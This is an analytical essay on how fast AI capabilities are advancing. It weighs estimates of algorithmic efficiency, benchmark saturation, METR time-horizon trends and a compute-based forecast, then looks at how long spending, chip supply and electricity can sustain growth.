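Estimates of algorithmic efficiency range from 3x a year to 60x, largely because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error in predicting text halved about every eight months (95% interval of 5 to 14 months), or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it excludes changes that make a model better at answering questions but not at predicting text.

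*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI and used it to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. The result includes gains from better fine-tuning and from training data that suits the benchmarks. The central estimate is about 6x a year, but the range runs from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x, which would be fast enough to explain the whole speed-up.

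*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Catching up is easier than being first because developers know that the ability is achievable, can copy published methods, and can sometimes train on a stronger model's answers.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Share of progress from algorithms if compute grows 5x |
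|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6x (1x to 50x) | 53% (0% to 71%) |
| Scher | 16x to 60x | 63% to 72% |

The last column applies the pace rule, and it is the main reason the estimates matter for forecasts. If algorithms provide 70% of progress and would keep improving regardless, progress would slow fairly mildly when compute stopped growing. If they provide 41%, the pace would fall by more than half. The estimates don't show that algorithmic progress accelerated in 2024, because they rise down the table as the definition changes, and each is an average over its own period.

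Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 146.1 on the index, less than a point below Grok 4, which had come out four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 120 times less than Grok 4. That gap reflects how efficiently the two companies used their compute as well as what the field learned between the releases. If it were all due to progress in the field, efficiency would be improving more than a millionfold a year, which is absurd. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, such as Kimi, optimise harder for benchmarks. If so, the scores understate Grok 4's lead.

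Cases like this support the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the link between training compute and performance has become uncertain and is changing quickly. Small models now regularly beat much larger ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scores 116.3 on the ECI, while the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, released seven months earlier, scores 111.7. Hooker thinks developers who rely on scale alone will miss improvements from better data, better training after pretraining and more computation when answering.

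Part of that contrast comes from counting parameters instead of compute. The small model has a twenty-second of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about four times as much text, so it took a fifth of the compute. When the methods are the same, larger models still usually score higher. In both the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, the largest model scores highest and the smallest lowest. Hooker has good grounds for saying that compute is a poor guide to which of two models is better, particularly when they come from different years. But a company that wants to set a new record has to use the latest methods anyway, and more compute still helps.

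Gundlach and colleagues challenge the assumption that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they tried to reproduce the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much worse the models became. These innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others they found in a survey of published research accounted for less than another factor of 10. For small models, total efficiency improved by less than 100x in 11 years, or about 1.5x a year.

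Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The two have scaling laws with different exponents, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The researchers extrapolated this advantage to large models and could account for a gain of 6,930x.

If most gains work this way, growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency aren't separate terms in the pace rule. Part of the measured algorithmic progress came from using existing algorithms with more compute, and that part would end when compute stopped growing. This fits the model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. It doesn't help explain 2024, because compute growth didn't change then, so the gains that depend on it wouldn't have changed either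 unless a new method scaled better than the old one. Reasoning models could be such a method, but the paper's experiments don't cover them.

### The false slowdown on MMLU

The opposite claim, that AI progress has slowed while spending has soared, rests partly on benchmarks where models already score near the maximum. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that yearly gains on the MMLU exam questions fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi concludes that returns are diminishing and uses this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would make each further improvement cheaper.

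The yearly gain on MMLU had to shrink, however good the models became, because scores cannot exceed 100%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and Gopher scored 60% in 2021. If the best score had kept rising by 16.1 points a year, it would have reached 92% in 2023 and 108% in 2024.

The practical limit is lower still, because some of the questions are faulty and a perfect model would lose marks on many of them. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer in the key or no correct option.

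Whether progress appears to have slowed or sped up can depend on the highest score assumed to be achievable. Suppose the 3.6-point gain in 2025 took the best score from 89% to 92.6%. If 100% is achievable, the odds of a correct answer rose 1.5x that year, compared with 1.9x in 2021, so progress slowed. If the ceiling is 95%, the ratio of correct answers to achievable answers still missed rose 2.6x in 2025, compared with 2.0x in 2021, so progress sped up. Five points of uncertainty about the ceiling therefore makes the test useless for judging pace at this level. On the ECI, the record rose 12.4 points in the year to December 2025, more than three times its rise in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

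El Louadi's spending figures don't establish a slowdown either, because spending would also rise with each step if progress were steady and each step cost the same multiple of the one before. But the figures are evidence against the idea that AI had already made its own improvement cheap by 2025.

Tests can also hide progress when scores are very low. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that AI systems would score so poorly on a good benchmark of remote work that a straight line through their results might put success decades or even centuries away. He considers this forecast unreasonable because scores on past benchmarks haven't risen in straight lines. Even when models improve steadily, their scores on a single test usually rise slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again.

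### Could the index create a false speed-up?

The ECI has no maximum score, so it can avoid MMLU's problem as long as people keep writing harder tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more benchmarks in July 2026, seven of which feed into the index. Even so, the best models' scores are becoming less certain. The 90% interval was 3.2 points wide for o3 in April 2025 and is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Those 6.4 points equal more than five months of progress at the current rate, so a slowdown lasting a few months could easily go unnoticed.

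A more basic difficulty is that a one-point gain may not mean the same increase in capability everywhere on the index. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The intervals depend on the assumptions of the statistical model. A different curve could stretch the upper part of the scale relative to the lower part and make steady progress look like acceleration, or it could hide a real acceleration. METR's time horizons provide some reassurance, because they are measured in minutes of human work and their growth also sped up in 2024. But Epoch AI puts that speed-up at 40%, less than half of the index's 90%.

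*General capability* also points out that people choose benchmarks in response to what models can do. Developers then train their models with those benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI accepts that this can inflate some models' scores, and tries to limit the effect by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards.

The most serious distortion may come from the subjects the benchmarks cover. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. All three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to write working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. This is weak evidence that progress elsewhere stayed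 at its old pace, because the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era.

If the speed-up is mostly confined to checkable work, the missing resources are easier to account for. A developer whose total compute grows 3x a year can increase the resources it devotes to mathematics and programming much faster than that by moving compute and staff from other work. Progress in those subjects would then outpace the growth of the total budget without any fall in the cost ratio, but only until the shift was complete. The calculation's figures of 21x and 170x would also overestimate what AI as a whole needed, because they assume that all of AI sped up as much as the index did.

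## A forecast of task length if compute growth slows

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score because it is measured in hours of human work. Whitfill and colleagues use it in the most explicit model so far of the claim that AI progress depends on growth in compute. Their November 2025 forecast puts some milestones years later than extrapolating the trend would. The horizon has since grown much faster than they assumed, with no comparable change in compute.

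### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the tasks have no valid human times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

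METR then runs an AI system about six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate *p* to the task length *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

More capable systems have a higher *a*, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which *p* is one half, which makes the left side zero, so log₂ *t* = *a* / *b*. If *a* is 6, *b* is 1 and *t* is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 24.

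The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the AI works on them. A system with a two-hour horizon does not have even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the tasks METR used at the time. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would often be faster.

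*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3x a year.

### A model with compute as its only input

Whitfill and colleagues start from the observation that the time horizon and developers' R&D compute each grew at a steady exponential rate from 2019 to 2025. R&D compute includes both training and experiments.

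They assume that the horizon, *Y*, depends only on effective training compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. They also assume that algorithms improve according to Jones's equation, with compute for experiments, *E*, as the only research input. As with chips, if that input grows steadily, efficiency ends up growing at *λ*/*β* times the same rate. Writing *g* for the growth rate of each quantity,

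*g*_Y = *γ* × (*g*_C + (*λ*/*β*) × *g*_E)

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. All the growth rates were constant between 2019 and 2025, so *γ* must have been constant too. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of R&D compute, they both grow at its rate, *g*_R, and the equation becomes

*g*_Y = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × *g*_R

The factors multiplying *g*_R are constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute. This is the pace rule with each doubling of the horizon as a step. If compute growth falls from 4x a year to 2x, the logarithm of the growth factor halves, so a horizon doubling time of 7 months becomes 14 months.

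To use the result, a forecaster needs only the past ratio between the growth rates of compute and the horizon, not the values of *γ*, *λ* or *β*. Whitfill and colleagues estimated this ratio for OpenAI, the developer with the most data available, by reconstructing its R&D compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's figures. Converting dollars to FLOP required some guesswork about which chips OpenAI had used. They found that compute and the horizon had grown at nearly the same rate.

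### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *γ* is constant, a log-log plot of horizon against compute should be a straight line for models built with the same methods, with the same slope for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from ordinary benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks.

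The researchers had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude in compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (a partial R² of 0.906). The line levelled off for the largest models, possibly because the largest Llama 3.1 model was trained on too little text for its size. To correct for this, they used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss, and the R² rose to 0.949.

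Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because they had only two model families, they measured Llama less carefully than METR usually does, and some of the levelling-off remained after the correction. They also note that a constant *γ* is compatible with models other than theirs. The test covers only how the horizon responds to training compute, so it can't show whether algorithms improve more slowly when experiments slow down.

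The estimated *γ* is 0.454, so each doubling of the horizon takes 2^(1/0.454), or about 4.6, times as much effective compute. This ratio is largely independent of the historical pace. If training compute grows 5x a year and better algorithms multiply its effect each year by the 2.8x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, the pace rule gives log 14 / log 4.6, or 1.7 doublings a year. That is one about every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues observed.

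The exact match is partly luck. Whitfill and colleagues worked backward from the observed pace to estimate the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and got 3.5x a year with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x.

### The forecast

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecast, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, and assumed that price-performance would keep improving as it had since 2018. In this projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. OpenAI has since revised its plans, and Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

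If compute growth slows, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach it about seven years later than on the old trend.

A slowdown delays longer tasks more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after it begins. Suppose the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14. A milestone that was two doublings away when the slowdown began arrives 14 months late, and one that was eight doublings away arrives 56 months late. Requiring higher reliability also adds to the delay, because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours but a 50% horizon of at least 16. With that gap, reaching any given length at 80% reliability takes at least two more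 doublings than at 50%, which would add at least 14 months to the delay in this example.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The main model leaves out research labour. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add it as a second input to algorithmic progress, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They argue that a company that slows its compute investment would probably slow its hiring too, which would bring the result back towards 50%.

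The effect of labour is small because staff numbers grow slowly, even though labour has about twice the exponent of experimental compute in the estimate of algorithmic research that Whitfill and colleagues use. With their exponents, progress could keep its pace despite a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x a year if effective research labour grew about 6.7x a year instead of 1.6x. No company can hire that fast, but AI systems that did research might supply the labour. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only until software progress becomes self-sustaining in this way.

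They also assume that compute for training and for experiments grows at similar rates. An appendix gives a second condition under which the result would hold without that assumption, but it isn't close to being met if training is only a tenth of R&D compute, as they assume elsewhere. A developer facing a slowdown could raise training from a tenth of its compute to half. With *γ* at 0.454, this fivefold increase would roughly double the horizon. The developer could only do this once, and running fewer experiments would slow later improvements in algorithms.

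A constant *γ* is the most optimistic of their assumptions. When they let *γ* change with compute, the fit improves to 0.972 and *γ* declines as compute grows, so each doubling of the task horizon requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability then comes seven years late instead of two. Nguyen and Fithian found a different reason to doubt that *γ* is constant. They estimated how difficult each METR task is for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

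The most serious weakness is that the history contains only one growth rate for each trend. The growth rates of two steady exponentials always have a constant ratio, whether or not one trend causes the other. Investment, staff and revenue also grew quickly in those years, and better AI systems may have persuaded investors to pay for more compute. The same history fits a model in which algorithms improve 3.5x a year regardless of compute growth. The next table shows how much the choice of model matters if compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year and task length had been doubling every 7 months.

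| Assumption | Doubling time afterwards |
|---|---|
| Algorithms depend on compute alone | 14 months |
| Algorithms depend on compute and staff, and hiring continues | about 13 months |
| Algorithms improve 3.5x a year regardless | about 9.5 months |
| Algorithms depend on compute alone, and *γ* declines | 14 months at first, then longer |

Only a real slowdown in compute, or a developer that cut its experiments while others didn't, could show which row is right.

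### The doubling time fell

Two months after the forecast, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The horizon's doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 131 days (95% interval of 107 to 161), and since 2024 every 89 days.

The 89-day doubling time is uncertain. METR gives no interval for it, and the old tasks gave 109 days. Changing the tasks lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Other estimates are closer to four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR's original chart shows a doubling every four months. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI.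 At 14 points a year, it would double every 4.3 months.

To explain this speed-up, compute would have to grow about as fast as the time horizon in Whitfill and colleagues' model, because OpenAI's R&D compute and its time horizon had grown at almost the same rate. Compute would need to grow 8x a year if the horizon doubles every four months, and 17x a year if it doubles every 89 days. OpenAI's total compute has grown about 3x a year, so the speed-up must have come mostly from something else, or the measure exaggerates it.

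Nguyen and Fithian's finding suggests how the measure might exaggerate progress. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, so the trend since 2024 starts in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour. The horizon then doubled roughly every three months, reaching about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 a year later.

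The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the faster trend to rapid growth in reinforcement learning, and its author expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027. If that is right, the model's link between horizon growth and total compute growth would only temporarily stop holding.

AI assistance is another possible cause of faster progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the METR researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses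 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Training compute is also only one input in Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which experiments drive algorithmic progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Once he allows for that, AI assistance accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, compute explains more of the recent speed-up than METR's finding about training suggests, although compute would have grown partly in response to better AI.

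Whatever caused the faster trend, it makes the forecast's dates obsolete. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026, and a working month, about 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings longer. At four months per doubling, an AI system would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 plan begins. The slowdown therefore wouldn't delay that milestone, but it would still delay longer horizons and higher reliability. Whether horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth is untested, because compute growth hasn't slowed.

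### When the tasks became too short

METR can measure a system's horizon well only if the system fails many of the test tasks. The expanded set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated.

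Choices in the analysis also began to affect the results more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that one statistical correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but barely changed those of older models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. From then on, the chart couldn't show whether exponential growth was continuing or slowing down.

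In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America, some of them continue to improve exponentially, but AI systems do worse when a task requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

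Horizons are also much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. Naam estimates from company data that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He argues that these horizons are growing much more slowly than those on METR's tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows less sign of stagnation on longer tasks. It estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as the old METR trend, though from a much lower starting point.

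### The S-curve and the models that came after it

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in the horizon had already begun to slow. Their S-curve for METR's data has its turning point on 6 June 2025, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each year. They used 15 record-setting models, the latest being GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. A later version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

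The S-curve fits those 15 models far better than METR's exponential when error is measured in minutes, with a mean squared error of 27 rather than 340. But this measure gives more weight to the longest horizons, so missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% counts as much as missing a 17-minute one by 100%. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

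A symmetric S-curve reaches its turning point at half its maximum. The two models closest to that point, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, which implies a maximum of roughly 200 minutes. Later models quickly passed that maximum. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's change of tasks explains part of the difference, but even if the maximum rises by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did, it is only a little over five hours. METR had warned that when the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can produce wildly different maximums.

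Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to refute. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model's abilities and one for reasoning. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The product stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so the horizons METR published up to May can't be used to test the plateau.

The second model's forecast seems to have been too low even before July. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a METR researcher. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours more than seven months before that date. The November update and the ECI's steady rise to September are also evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, though neither uses the same tasks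 as the original fit.

Ge and colleagues aimed to show that the data couldn't establish continued exponential growth, not to rule it out, and they were right that 15 data points can fit very different futures. They also proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one starts to flatten. Growth after mid-2026 could therefore mean that a third technology, such as AI assistance with research, has taken over from reasoning. That would be consistent with the general idea of a series of S-curves but not with the forecast of a plateau, which assumed no such breakthrough.

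## How long spending, chips and power can keep growing

Forecasts of an AI slowdown usually assume that spending on compute can't keep growing so fast. Much of that spending comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet, so we can start with their capital expenditure (capex), which is what they spend on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

### What companies plan to spend

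The Financial Times added up the four companies' plans after the first-quarter results of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's report of that count, they spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the plans for 2026 came to at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The October cut came from Microsoft, which expects to spend $5 billion less because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

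The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet's finance chief said its capex would increase significantly, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). The first figures should come with the results in late January. Outside estimates differ a lot. The broker JM Financial projects $935 billion, up 28% from about $730 billion in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America's estimate goes as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), though it may cover more than these four companies.

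Adding SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, to JM Financial's projection raises the growth in spending from 28% to 48%. SpaceX plans to increase its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

OpenAI rents much of its compute, so its spending plans overlap with those of the companies that own the data centres. In February 2026, it gave investors a compute spending target of $600 billion. By July, the plan had reportedly grown to $750 billion by 2030 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and a presentation from the same month gave a still higher figure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). These are all totals over several years, so they don't show how fast OpenAI's spending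 would grow from one year to the next, which is needed to apply the pace rule.

### How much compute the money buys

Growth in the compute bought each year equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in price-performance, or compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves 49% a year after adjusting for inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Capex figures aren't adjusted for inflation, so the matching estimate is Epoch AI's figure in current dollars, 45%. Spending grows 1.77x a year, so the compute bought grows about 2.6x a year (1.77 × 1.45). Epoch AI gets a similar rate, 2.5x, by counting the chips that manufacturers sell.

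If spending grew only 5% a year, roughly as fast as the economy in current dollars, purchases of compute would still grow about 1.5x a year because chips would keep getting better. Progress from compute would then run at a little under half its 2026 pace (log 1.52 / log 2.57 is about 0.44). With a more cautious 1.3x a year for price-performance, growth in compute would fall from 2.3x to about 1.4x a year, and progress from compute would run at 37% of its 2026 pace.

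| Spending after 2026 | Growth in spending | Growth in compute bought | Pace from compute, relative to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as in 2026 | 77% | 2.6x | 100% |
| $1,163 billion in 2027 | 59% | 2.3x | 89% |
| $1 trillion in 2027 | 37% | 2.0x | 73% |
| $935 billion in 2027 | 28% | 1.9x | 66% |
| Grows with the economy | 5% | 1.5x | 45% |
| Stops growing | 0% | 1.45x | 39% |

Progress can therefore slow even while spending grows. If JM Financial is right about 2027, the four companies will spend another record amount, but their purchases of compute will contribute a third less to the pace of progress than in 2026.

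The table leaves out several things, some of which would soften the slowdown. Companies keep the chips they bought in earlier years. If purchases had been growing 2.6x a year and their growth fell to 1.5x, total capacity would still grow 1.9x in the first year and 1.7x in the second, ignoring chips that wear out. If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute and efficiency keeps improving 3x a year, the pace in the row for spending that grows with the economy would be 74%, not 45%. Customers who are happy with today's abilities would hardly notice a slowdown, because the price of those abilities is falling quickly.

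Other omissions could make the slowdown worse. Price-performance improves in spurts, as it did with Blackwell chips, so a gap of a couple of years between chip generations could by itself look like a slowdown. Epoch AI's figures also stop at the end of 2025, use chips' theoretical top speeds and leave out the rest of the server.

Renting compute became more expensive in 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that prices for its older Nvidia chips had risen 30% to 50% in one quarter (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Oracle charged 20% more when customers renewed expiring contracts. So a developer that rents its chips can spend much more without getting much more compute, even as the specifications of new chips improve.

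Capex also pays for buildings. At Alphabet, about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. If those shares stay the same, they don't affect the growth rate. But companies build data centres before filling them with chips, so a year of heavy construction can come before a year of fast growth in compute.

### Electricity, chips and memory

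Growth in AI compute is limited by how many chips can be made and powered, however much money is available. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined the limits set by electricity, chip production, data and delays in passing results between chips. It found that electricity and chip production were the tightest limits, and that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. If the largest run keeps growing 5x a year, it would reach that size around early 2029. The estimate is very uncertain, but it allows roughly two more years of growth at the present rate after 2026, and perhaps four if the true limit is 25 times higher.

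Electricity limits individual sites first, and a training run is easiest to do in one place. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest site would then grow about 2.2x a year, far below the 5x annual growth in training compute.

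If Meta used all of Hyperion for a single nine-month training run, with the chips at 40% of their top speed, the run would use about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 70 times as much as Grok 4. If the run started in January 2028, training compute would have grown 3.7x a year since Grok 4. Sustaining 5x a year would take a larger site than any Epoch AI lists, or a run spread across several sites.

There are plenty of chips for larger training runs at present. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that buyers acquired the equivalent of about 5.4 million H100s in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times the capacity of Colossus 2. But training compute has been growing 5x a year while the computing power of all AI chips sold grows 2.5x, so the largest run's share of the world's capacity doubles each year. If that share is 3% now, it would reach about 100% in five years. Long before then, growth in training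 compute would have to fall towards 2.5x a year, which is 57% of its present pace on a logarithmic scale. Sales growth has itself already slowed from roughly 6x a year in 2023.

Chip production depends on a few suppliers, and their recent revenue growth gives some idea of where the shortages are. According to NDTV Profit, revenue rose 41% at TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, and 328% at SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory they need. A memory maker can't quadruple its output in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. Expensive memory raises the cost of each chip, which may reduce the improvement in price-performance during 2026.

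A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, so companies are now ordering the capacity they will use in 2028 and 2029. If they cut orders tomorrow, developers might not feel the full effect for two years. Vertiv, which supplies power and cooling equipment for data centres, names power, permits and skilled workers as the main obstacles to building them. Microsoft's October cut suggests that these obstacles already limit how quickly companies can spend.

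Data centre permits became less certain in November 2026, when voters in the US midterm elections favoured restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Two days later, companies that make chips and other equipment for data centres led a fall in technology stocks. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes it as the worst since the pandemic. Companies can still build elsewhere, but moving a project takes time, and they may not find another site with enough power.

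Developers can make up for a shortage of new capacity by training for longer, but only until runs reach their practical limit, around 2027. Training compute now grows 5x a year. If longer runs contribute 1.53x a year of that, as they did in earlier models, growth falls to 3.3x a year once runs stop getting longer, even if nothing else changes.

### Does each step pay for the next?

If better models bring in enough revenue to pay for the next increase in compute, developers won't need patient investors. In *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about 10x a year. He also wrote that the value to society of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment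 to stop in the near future.

Altman's assumption that intelligence grows with the logarithm of spending is the same as assuming that each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the cost by a constant factor. His estimate of how fast prices fall is roughly right, since it is at the top of the 5–10x range in *The Price of Progress*. His conclusion depends on his claim about the value of intelligence, for which he offers the least evidence.

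Suppose each step costs 10 times as much as the last. For each step to pay for the next, revenue must also grow at least 10-fold per step. If value grows exponentially but by less than that, say 3-fold per step, costs will soon overtake it. If it grows super-exponentially, the multiple keeps rising, from 3 to 5 and then past 10, so investment eventually pays off. But a developer could run out of money before then, and it can't collect all the value it creates. When the price of a given ability falls 10-fold in a year, most of the benefit goes to customers, and the developer has to offer something better to keep its revenue.

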